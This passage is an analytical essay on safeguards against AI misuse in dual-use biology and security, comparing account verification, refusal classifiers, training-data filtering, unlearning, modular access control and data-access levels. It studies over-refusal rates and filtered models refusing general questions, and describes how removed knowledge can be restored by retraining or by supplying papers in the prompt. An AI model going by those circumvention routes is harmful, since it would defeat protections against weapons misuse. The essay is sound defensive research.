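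Checking an account also doesn't establish who is using it. Someone may steal or buy the login, or a colleague may borrow it. Most of the programmes' security rules address this risk. A key that expires after a week limits how long a thief can use it, and phishing-resistant sign-in makes stolen passwords much less useful. Rules about company-controlled devices and outbound network traffic further protect Red Team users. These measures help against outsiders but do little to stop an approved employee from misusing the model.

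Organisations also give access to people the developer may know little about. On a Team plan, approval for Defense Access covers every user, and the tier has no default limit on the number of users. This is convenient for a small company where several people do some security work, but it means the company is verified rather than each user. Anthropic does advise larger organisations to give each team only the tier it needs, and to give no access to people who do no security work.

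The hardest case is a scientist with a real post whose intentions are unclear. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report that included several such cases. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company's statement that the scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording describes a possible use of the research and leaves the scientists' intentions open.

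These cases cast some doubt on the idea that verification deters nearly all misusers. Working scientists are the most likely to hold the certificates Wybitul would require for high-risk biology. If any of the five meant harm, they might have passed a credential check and received more detailed help than the public model would give. In the earlier formula, *q* would be close to *p* for people like them.

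The scientists may equally have been doing legitimate research that looked alarming from outside, as much dual-use work does. If so, Anthropic cut off the kind of researchers a verification programme is meant to serve. A passport or a university letter would not settle which explanation is right, but a research plan approved by an independent biosafety committee might help.

Five cases are far too few to estimate how common the problem is. Anthropic chose which of the cases it detected to publish, and it gave no count of harmless scientists who did similar work or of misusers it missed. The cases suggest that developers need to keep monitoring people after approving them, because what a scientist does over many conversations can reveal more than a credential checked once. That makes it easier to justify retaining verified users' data, even though this is unwelcome to laboratories with unpublished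 results.

Even with monitoring, the company has to judge a scientist's purpose from fragments of a project. Gounder points out that no law required Anthropic to block the five. Another developer could have read the same conversations and let them continue.

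## What removing knowledge takes from every user

A developer who removes knowledge from a model must decide which documents and facts to remove before anyone uses the model, but doesn't have to judge a scientist's purpose. A mistake in that decision affects every user, including verified scientists.

### How a filter misjudges documents

Data filtering begins with examples of the material to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to pick out technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on dual-use biology, then to check that each term was relevant to biological risk by itself. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of those terms.

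Many of these terms belong to ordinary medicine. A random sample of 100 includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "paratope", which is the part of an antibody that binds its target. An article about how vaccination produces antibodies could easily contain two of them and be removed, so the vaccine designer would lose part of her field's literature. The team kept a term if at least 40% of its appearances were in the dual-use papers, so up to 60% could be in general biology.

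On two sets of test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the material it was meant to catch, but 42% to 56% of what it flagged was flagged by mistake. The looser filter therefore passed flagged documents to a classifier, which estimated the probability that each one concerned dual-use biology. When the team removed only documents with a probability above 0.5, the filter dropped 0.94% of the documents in the main stage of training, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. The classifier thus rated about eight in nine of the blocklisted documents as probably harmless.

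In its main experiments, the team set the classifier's cut-off at 0.0105, so it removed a document if any part had roughly a 1% chance or more of containing the targeted material. Random samples of the documents this cautious setting removed include an encyclopedia page about a basketball tournament, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. The first two mention the COVID-19 pandemic, which O'Brien and colleagues identify as a common cause of false alarms. The samples also include an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics to treat resistant infections, which a clinician might well ask about.

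The harmless knowledge most at risk from filtering is the kind that specialists need. A model usually learns a fact from many documents, so losing one rarely matters, and general knowledge survives an imprecise filter. But a specialist fact may appear in only a few dozen papers, nearly all using the same technical vocabulary, and a filter that selects documents by their vocabulary can remove every one.

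A better classifier should help, but developers can't easily tell in advance how well one will work. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers at Anthropic on test documents written by a language model. A version of Claude with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But when the team added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained without filtering. The team suspects that the real documents were too different from the test documents.

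The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering an effective safeguard against some unwanted abilities, but lists cost, errors and damage to the quality of the training data as obstacles. It adds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. If filtering also works less well on narrow topics, Marshall and colleagues' proposal to remove only the highest-risk tier would be hard to carry out. Developers who wanted a reliable result would have to remove more knowledge, which would hurt legitimate users.

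### Why unlearning damages nearby subjects

Unlearning is cheaper than filtering because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, but it gives less control over what else changes. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has some of the clearest measurements of the damage. It introduces a multiple-choice test of knowledge closely related to biological, cyber and chemical weapons, and an unlearning method called CUT, designed to lower models' scores on the test.

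CUT needs two collections of text, one to forget and one to keep. For a topic such as penetration testing, the developer tells the model in one short statement that it is a novice at the topic and in another that it is an expert. The difference between the model's internal activity in the two cases gives a direction, *v*, that points from expert towards novice. The developer then trains the model further to minimize the total error *F* + α*R*. *F* measures how far the model's activity on the text to forget is from its original activity shifted along *v*. *R* measures how much its activity on the text to keep has changed, and a higher α limits that change more strongly.

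*R* protects only knowledge that resembles the text to keep. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles as that text, so the training did little to protect introductory virology. They had also collected ordinary biology papers for this purpose, but CUT worked better without them, because papers so close to the forbidden subject could teach it to the model again. Dangerous and harmless facts about viruses depend on many of the same concepts, such as how a virus enters a cell, so disrupting those concepts affects both.

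The security topics that Li and colleagues selected for removal with CUT included malware analysis, reverse engineering and penetration testing, which make up a large part of defenders' work.

Researchers removed biology and security knowledge from two open models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B, then tested them on the targeted knowledge and on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Guessing would score about 25% on each test.

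| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Targeted security | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| Virology (MMLU) | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College biology (MMLU) | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Computer security (MMLU) | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| College computer science (MMLU) | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
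| All of MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Zephyr showed no remaining knowledge on the virology questions, while its overall score fell by only 1.5 points. Yi also lost nearly all of its virology knowledge, but it lost more in other subjects. Its score fell by 38 points in computer security and by 15 in college computer science, most of which has nothing to do with attacks.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT removed too much knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The alternatives at the time were worse. One earlier method lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score to 45.2% and still left most of the targeted biology knowledge in place. These results date from 2024 and concern models that few people would now choose for serious work, so we can't judge from them how precise the best current method is.

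The team also tried CUT on harmless subjects. Removing physics lowered the model's mathematics score only slightly, from 34.6% to 33.5%, although a score that close to guessing had little room to fall. Removing international and professional law lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 32.4%. The model's knowledge of legal theory apparently depended on much the same concepts as its knowledge of particular laws.

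Li and colleagues conclude that removing knowledge suits biology better than security. They think a model could lose the history of weapons programmes without becoming much worse at helping develop countermeasures, whereas most security knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

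### What a general score hides

MMLU covers 57 subjects. If each counted equally, a 30-point drop in one would lower the average by about half a point. A developer could easily dismiss that as noise, even though a specialist in that subject would find the model useless.

O'Brien and colleagues present evidence that their filters did little harm, but it doesn't show whether the models lost knowledge of virology or medical genetics. MMLU fell only slightly, from 44.92% to 43.21% under the strict filter and to 44.82% under the looser one. The team also reports separate scores for two parts of MMLU, one with no biology and one with high-school and college biology. Both parts leave out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the knowledge the filters were meant to remove, so neither score would show a loss there.

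Even the test on which a model is meant to score lower after removal covers useful knowledge. Of the 1,520 biology questions in Li and colleagues' test, 345 concern viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. One is about which vector works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist has to know before choosing one. Li and colleagues recognise the medical benefits of this research but argue that wide public access to information about viral vectors has little value and could do harm.

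When a filtered model gets that question wrong, researchers count the error as a success. Measures of collateral loss therefore leave out what dual-use researchers lose, as do Anthropic's false-positive rate and BioTIER's permit score.

Anthropic's own results look reassuring. Chen and colleagues used a classifier to score training documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one in each pair with the high-scoring documents and one without. At the threshold they chose, removing the documents lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, mathematics, code or prose.

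But this filter removed fairly little. Guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points, or a third. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed 42% of the above-chance score on a multiple-choice test of the targeted biology, although it reduced the model to guessing on a harder version. CUT removed nearly 90%. Filtering may look gentler than unlearning partly because it removed less of the targeted knowledge. Chen and colleagues observed that when a filter was too aggressive, the main losses were in chemistry and biology.

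### More precise removal in 2026

Newer work suggests that a developer can remove most of a subject with much less damage to related subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. Their filter worked on individual tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If one sentence on a gardening page was about an infection, the model could still learn from the rest of the page, whereas an ordinary filter has to keep or drop the whole page.

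In models with 521 million parameters, removing tokens from the training data reduced biology knowledge less than removing whole documents did, when both reduced medical knowledge by the same amount. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams after filtering. Removing tokens slightly reduced their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on their scores in other subjects.

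This is the best result so far for people in neighbouring fields. However, Rathi and Radford counted MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions as part of medicine, the subject they wanted to remove. Their biology score is also broad enough that it could stay high even if the model lost a small specialty.

*DETER* (2026) tests a harsher technique called suppression, which leaves out the unwanted text and also trains the model against it. Suppressing whole medical documents also damaged the model's knowledge of biology. Suppressing only the medical tokens did less damage, but made it easier to train the medical knowledge back in. The paper compared the two versions at the same level of general performance, so a developer who looked only at the general score would have missed this tradeoff between usefulness to biologists and security.

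The loss also seems to grow with model size. Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For whole-document filtering the figure was about one thirtieth, and both effects were weaker in smaller models. Developers would welcome this trend because the safeguard gets stronger as models improve, but doctors using a filtered model would fall further behind everyone else with each new generation.

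### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking material

Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro because a company can't screen requests to a model that runs on other people's computers. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) finds the launch announcement unusually frank about how Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. But the announcement is not a technical report, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments described above.

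The resulting drop on Moonshot's hacking test, from 90.5% to 81%, doubled the share of tasks the model failed. Constantin puts the previous Kimi model's score at 33%, so a security team that upgraded would lose part of the improvement but still get a far more capable tool than before.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the change as a reduction in "cyber-offensive capabilities", but defenders use some of those capabilities too. A tester who builds an exploit to confirm that a flaw is dangerous relies on the same skill that Moonshot's test measures, so a model that scores lower on that test is less useful to the tester.

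Exploit tests don't cover the skills needed for much other defensive work, such as reading logs, explaining how malware behaves and writing patches. Yi-34B's computer security score fell from 84% to 46%, which is a reason to measure those skills before and after removing knowledge from a model. We can't use that drop to predict Kimi's results, because the two developers used different methods on very different models.

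Moonshot's approach may have spared more defensive knowledge than Li and colleagues' did. According to Maier, the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. If the cut affected only this stage, the base model would still have learned about computer security from its original training text, but the new model would have had less practice at turning that knowledge into working attacks. That would be better for most defenders, though it would also leave attackers with more knowledge to build on.

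### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers can remove knowledge more cleanly from biological models, because sequence databases already record which organism each sequence came from. Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from all the domains of life, had no training data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. This excludes the viruses that cause influenza and AIDS, but also those that harm only crops.

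*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so virologists can't tell exactly how much they lost. Earlier research did make this comparison for ESM3-open, a protein model whose developers left out a large set of viral proteins. Leaving them out made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins.

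The same paper also compares versions of another protein model, ESM-2, trained with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effects, and each ranking was scored by its correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. The average across the 186 sets on other proteins was largely unchanged.

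The losses behind that average varied widely by virus family. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Filtering would therefore make the model much less useful to an HIV researcher predicting which mutations matter, but would barely affect an influenza researcher doing the same work.

A second test asked the models to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. Most of the loss was among viruses that infect humans but were not on the team's list of pathogens of concern, so the filter did the most damage to research on viruses that the developers had less reason to worry about. The team's explanation is that this group consists mostly of retroviruses, on which the unfiltered model performed best and filtering could therefore cause the largest drop.

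Virologists also missed most of the benefit of larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered version but only 0.071 in the filtered one, 36% as much. On other proteins, the two versions improved almost equally. Like Rathi and Radford's results, this suggests that users whose subject is filtered out fall further behind as models grow.

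When the study's team removed only some viruses from a model with 650 million parameters, the damage was largely limited to the families they had removed. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as one that covered only viruses infecting humans, but raised the average error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

If Evo 2 behaves similarly, its developers could have kept many plant viruses in the training data without making the model much better at human ones. They may still have had reason to leave plant viruses out, since someone could use them to attack crops. But the study gives developers reason to decide family by family which viruses to exclude, which would keep models useful to researchers whose viruses pose little danger.

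### How the loss appears to a user

A user can see an open refusal, but may not notice a gap in a model's knowledge. To see what such a gap looks like, Rathi and Radford gave their filtered models common medical questions from the public and had another AI model grade the answers. After token filtering, the answers scored about three to four times lower than an unfiltered model's for relevance and coherence, and 10 to 20 times lower for correctness. Filtering whole documents caused a smaller decline. Because correctness fell much further than coherence, some answers would have sounded more accurate than they were.

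Some of the bad answers had little to do with the question, and others got stuck repeating a word. One began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then listed bacteria over and over. A patient would probably notice that something was wrong with these. Other answers were mostly coherent but false, including one that named cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A worried person might believe that answer, and couldn't tell from it that the developer had removed medicine from the training data.

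The experiment used small models that had lost an entire subject. A larger model writes more fluently and has more surrounding knowledge to draw on, so I expect it would have fewer obvious breakdowns and make more plausible mistakes, but this experiment can't confirm that. An AI graded the answers, so the experiment also doesn't show whether human readers would have spotted the errors. Specialists in the field are much more likely to notice them than students or doctors reading outside their specialty.

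Unlearned models can be just as hard to recognise. Zephyr-7B's score on a test of conversation quality fell only from 7.33 to 7.20 after it lost its virology knowledge, so an ordinary chat would have given a user little reason to suspect a gap. The unlearned Yi-34B produced gibberish when Li and colleagues attacked it with text designed to force out a dangerous answer, but it is mainly attackers who would see this clear sign of missing knowledge.

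Biological models give even fewer clues. A protein model returns a score for each mutation whether or not its training data included a related virus, and an inaccurate score looks the same as an accurate one. The researcher may discover the problem only after testing the predicted mutations in the laboratory, which wastes far more time than a refused request.

Developers can warn users about the gap by training the model to decline questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer general ones. Models with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase on general questions. The model filtered by whole documents refused general questions almost as often as medical ones, so a developer who tried to warn users this way could end up with a model that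 also refuses questions it should answer.

Such a warning would also be imprecise. The filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed several related subjects could train the model to warn users that it lacks knowledge of the whole area, but would find it harder to train it to give neurologists and virologists different warnings.

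## Restoring removed knowledge for approved users

Verifying a virologist's identity doesn't help her if the model never learned virology. A developer has four ways to provide the missing knowledge. It can train a separate model for approved users, put the knowledge in a part of the model that it can switch on for them, train a filtered model further on restricted data, or give the model restricted documents when she asks a question.

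Anthropic's current access tiers don't restore removed knowledge, because Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards. If Anthropic also filtered something out of that model's training data, verifying a user won't bring it back.

### A separate model for each tier

The simplest design is to train one model on everything and another on filtered text, and reserve the first for approved users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls separate models the gold standard, because attackers have great difficulty extracting knowledge from a model that was never trained on it. The developer controls access through ordinary accounts, and approved scientists get a model trained on their subject along with everything else.

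Training a separate model for each combination of permissions is expensive. With *k* restricted subjects there are 2^*k* combinations, so four subjects could require 16 models. Few people need both virology and nuclear physics, so a developer might manage with one general model and one for each subject. That still means five training runs instead of one, which Roland and colleagues consider too expensive for the largest models. The developer must also keep every model running, even one that only a few hundred specialists use.

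A developer may be able to afford two versions of a model if they differ in only one subject. Constantin reports that Moonshot trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without cutting its hacking data, but used it only as a comparison in the launch figures. A company with two such versions could offer the stronger one to vetted security firms on its own servers. If it sent them the weights, it could not recall a leaked copy.

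### Modules that a developer can detach

A cheaper design keeps the restricted knowledge in one removable part of a single model. This is difficult because training normally spreads knowledge throughout a model. During training, the model predicts the next word fragment in a text, and the training software calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. These corrections are called gradients, and any document can change any parameter.

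*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each correction made to the model during training by a number chosen in advance for that kind of text, usually 1 to let the correction through or 0 to block it. If virology text can change only one region of the model, knowledge of virology should collect there, and the developer can later delete that region.

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with forests and trees as the restricted subject. When some of the forest stories had no label, routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, though the model also got worse at the other stories. They attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once a region of the model begins to specialise in a subject, the model also uses that region on unlabelled text about the subject, so the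 other parameters have less error to correct and learn less about it. This would be valuable in practice because every filter misses some documents.

A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 word fragments related to virology, including "virus", "antibodies" and "vaccine". Deleting the region at first harmed the model's performance on general text even more than on virology text, and the team had to repair it with a short round of further training. They then retrained the model on two virology documents to see how easily the knowledge returned. Its prediction error remained about 7% above the original level on virology text and 1% above on general text. This separation is modest, and the routed words include much of the vocabulary vaccine designers use.

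Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and named it selective gradient masking. Text that a classifier confidently labels as restricted can change only the dedicated parameters. For some of the harmless text, the software switches those parameters off so the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model normally.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. After deletion, it had less knowledge of biology than either of two models trained on filtered data: one without the biology articles, and one also without those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It was better at those three neighbouring subjects than the more strictly filtered model, so a chemist without approval would lose less than under the stricter filter. It needed about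 5% to 6% more computing to match an ordinary model on general knowledge.

The deleted knowledge was also hard to restore without permission. The model had to train on 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, while a model treated with a conventional unlearning method needed only 13 million. In a smaller test with Spanish as the restricted subject, the public version learned about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as a model normally would from one million.

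One training run produces a complete model for trusted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else. Shilov and colleagues suggest this use but leave most of the work on it to future research.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to each layer of the model. With four restricted subjects, the output of a layer is

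*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*x*) + *m*₅*E*₅(*x*)

where *x* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the shared core and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the user has approval for that subject and 0 if not.

The main test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for private code. During training, virology text always changed the virology module but changed the core only half the time. Changing the core less often would isolate the knowledge better but give approved virologists a weaker model.

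GRAM came close to the results of five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. Switching on all four modules did not make the model worse at virology, so a user approved for several subjects could have access to them all at once. GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, the team trained the two largest sizes only once each, and the largest gave an odd result on virology, which they attribute to its training settings.

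When half the training text had no labels, GRAM's public version still predicted text on the switched-off subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Roland and colleagues score this as 0.60. Filtering scored 0.85, so GRAM removed more. Much of what remained is probably general language ability, which helps with any text, and the gap between public and complete models widened with model size.

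These scores measure only how well a model predicts text, not whether an approved virologist would get useful answers. The team also doesn't know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A virology module, like a filter, could also deny ordinary virology to students without approval.

Marshall and colleagues propose removing only the highest-risk material, so a developer who followed their proposal might not need many modules. They would also keep the most dangerous listed pathogens restricted even for verified users, which might justify a second module or a filter.

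The developer's server would check the user's account to determine which of these modules to switch on. Wybitul proposes a version in which the model activates a module itself when a question requires it, and an outside mechanism detects the activation and stops the answer if the user lacks permission. An attacker who prevented the activation would also lose access to the module's knowledge. This version is still theoretical.

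### A key for open-weight models

If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep patient data private, a company can't switch modules on for it from a server. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues propose giving approved users a secret key instead (*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, 2026). Everyone downloads the same parameters, which normally work as the public model. The key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of them, and the rearranged model has the restricted abilities.

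The developer must train both arrangements together from the start, which adds about 5% to the cost of the main training. The developer then trains the keyed arrangement on the private material while penalising any change in the public one. In a model with 650 million parameters, only the keyed arrangement learned Spanish. With the key, a smaller model recalled all 400 facts in a set of invented biographies, and without the key it recalled none.

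The experiments used languages and invented people as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, because models this small can't be tested meaningfully on dangerous abilities. El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resists further training and the theft of part of a key. But if someone leaked a whole key, the developer could not withdraw it, since anyone might already have the matching weights.

### Further training on restricted data

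An approved institution could also start with a filtered model and train it on the material the developer left out. Roland and colleagues tested a low-compute version of this with an 800-million-parameter model. They trained the model without the four restricted subjects, froze it, and then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. Used one at a time, the adapters did about as well as GRAM's modules, but the model generally got worse when the team combined them.

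Adapters suited this test because it used only a small amount of restricted text. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that material added after the main training may be less effective than material present from the start. A virologist using a retrained model might therefore still be worse off than one using a model that was never filtered.

Further training has restored missing knowledge in the DNA model Evo 2. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe how some of them trained it on human viruses that its developers had left out. It became better at predicting the genomes of human viruses still outside its training data, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. A vaccine designer could use such predictions to prepare for new variants. But Evo 2 is an open model, so anyone with suitable sequences can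 attempt the same training without approval.

O'Brien and colleagues built filtered language models that were harder to retrain, even with about 300 million tokens from a collection of 24,453 documents. This protects well against attackers, but it would also hinder an approved laboratory, which might have only a few thousand papers on the viruses it studies.

That attack needed only about 17 hours of computing on two high-end chips, but its data came from a project that cost more than $200,000, including its tests. O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to assemble. This creates a risk for any restoration programme, because someone has to prepare a clean, well-organised set of the restricted material for approved institutions. A thief who copied that set would have the most expensive part of an attack, and one who stole the retrained model would not need to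 do the retraining.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments to reduce this risk. Approved scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results can leave. A model retrained on the most hazardous data must also stay inside. The environment's operator, rather than the company that made the model, therefore controls access.

OpenSAFELY in England and similar systems already let researchers analyse health records this way, but they don't train large AI models. Training them would need secure computing on a much bigger scale. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to take part. Even then, a virologist could use the restored model only where the operator allowed it, which may be awkward if her other software and unpublished results are elsewhere.

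### Supplying documents with the question

The simplest method leaves the filtered model unchanged and puts the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They had another AI model write the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

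One proposal is for a company to keep a database of dual-use documents and let its model search it only for trusted users. The company would not have to train anything, could add new papers as they appeared, and could end a user's access immediately.

The test was easy, though, because the abstract contained each answer. A vaccine designer may need a model to combine dozens of papers and identify contradictions between them, which takes background knowledge that no single document contains. A filtered model might correctly report which part of a virus an antibody binds and still be poor at working out what that means for a vaccine. Until someone tests filtered models on research questions like this, there will be better evidence that a document database restores access to facts than that it restores expertise.

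An attacker can also paste papers into the model's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that this may give the attacker little extra help, since anyone who can search for a paper can also read it. This argument is convincing for expert attackers but less so for novices, who might need the model to explain the paper.

Developers can block this route with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects. In the same experiments, circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but it would also stop them from using an approved scientist's documents. None of the defences worked when the team both retrained a model and gave it the abstracts.

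Protein models have a similar weakness. Testers who gave the filtered model ESM3 part of a known hazardous protein could often get it to reconstruct the rest, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

### Restricting the data by level of risk

Anyone with the right material can restore removed knowledge through further training or supplied documents, so the protection from removal depends partly on who can get that material. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data about pathogens.

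| Level | Data covered | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outdoors or avoid detection | Accredited identity |
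| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better | Screening in advance |

The two highest levels would also require a trusted research environment. Data like those of Carter and colleagues, who identified the parts of human papillomavirus that antibodies need, might fall under BDL-3 if a laboratory produced them today. The published study would stay open, because the proposal doesn't cover existing data. Scientists would therefore keep the data they already have, but attackers could also still use anything already public.

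The levels rest on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are especially important for teaching a model dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues want this tested, because some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If that works broadly, restricting the measurements would burden virologists without much benefit, and the levels would have to change. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to extend to other biological data.

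Scientists have reason to worry about delays in getting approval. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and applicants find it difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent board to write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. The rules would apply to both private and publicly funded laboratories. Other countries would need similar rules because open data cross borders easily.

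They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises COVID-19 as a test case. The exception would help once authorities had recognised the outbreak, but virologists would be comparing the first few samples of an unfamiliar virus before then.

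## Comparing the costs of refusal and removal

A developer can lift refusals for verified users and, with more work, can restore removed knowledge for them. Which approach is better for legitimate users depends on a few quantities, which the example below uses to count the requests each approach denies. The numbers are invented, so how the result changes with them matters more than the totals.

### A count of denied requests

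Suppose legitimate users send a model a million requests. Of these, *B* are harmless, *U* are dual-use, and *H* concern the highest-risk topics, as when a biosecurity researcher checks whether the model still contains dangerous knowledge.

Under refusal, the system blocks a share *f* of the harmless requests by mistake. It answers dual-use requests only from verified users, who send a share *v* of them, and refuses all highest-risk requests. Under removal, nobody gets dual-use or highest-risk answers, and collateral loss spoils a share *c* of the harmless ones. The numbers of legitimate requests denied are:

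Refusal: *fB* + (1 − *v*)*U* + *H*

Removal: *cB* + *U* + *H*

Let *B* be 970,000, *U* 29,000 and *H* 1,000, with *f* at 1%, *c* at 0.5% and *v* at 60%.

| | Harmless | Dual-use | Highest-risk | Total denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 9,700 | 11,600 | 1,000 | 22,300 |
| Removal | 4,850 | 29,000 | 1,000 | 34,850 |

In this example, refusal makes twice as many mistakes on harmless requests as removal, but it denies 12,550 fewer requests overall because verified users get answers to 17,400 dual-use requests. Without verification, refusal would deny 39,700 requests, more than removal would.

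Both approaches deny *H*, so it drops out of the comparison. Refusal denies fewer requests when

*vU* > (*f* − *c*)*B*

The left side is the number of dual-use answers that verification makes possible, and the right side is the number of extra mistakes that refusal makes on harmless requests. With the other numbers unchanged, removal is better for legitimate users if *v* is below about 17% or *f* is above about 2.3%. If *f* is no higher than *c*, refusal is better as soon as anyone is verified.

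Only users whom the developer has verified count towards *v*. Students in Campbell and colleagues' study who only claimed to be authorised gained nothing by it.

### Conditions that favour removal

Removal does better when legitimate users rarely need the dangerous knowledge. Wybitul's figure of 0.85% of Claude.ai conversations is a rough ceiling on the share of a general chatbot's conversations that involve dual-use biology. If *U* were 8,500 and *B* 990,500, refusal would deny fewer requests than removal only if *v* were above 58%. But Wybitul also cites a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.5% for Anthropic's classifiers. If *f* were that low, it would equal *c* and refusal would again deny fewer requests, so a difference of half a percentage point in false positives could determine which method is better for a general chatbot.

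Some capabilities have almost no legitimate users. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of DeepNude, an application that used AI to remove people's clothing from photographs. Legitimate users lose practically nothing if that ability is removed, and Anderljung and Hazell think it is good for a restriction to make such a system worthless.

Removal also does better when the dangerous knowledge is easy to separate from the rest. Leaving viral proteins out of a protein model's training data barely changed its performance on other proteins, so *c* is close to zero for most of its users. If *c* were zero in the main example, refusal would do better only if *v* were above 33%.

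Computer security may be at the other extreme. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats as an open question whether data filtering can limit hacking skills that are closely tied to defensive ones. If removal spoiled 3% of harmless requests, it would deny 59,100 requests in total, and refusal would do better even with no verified users.

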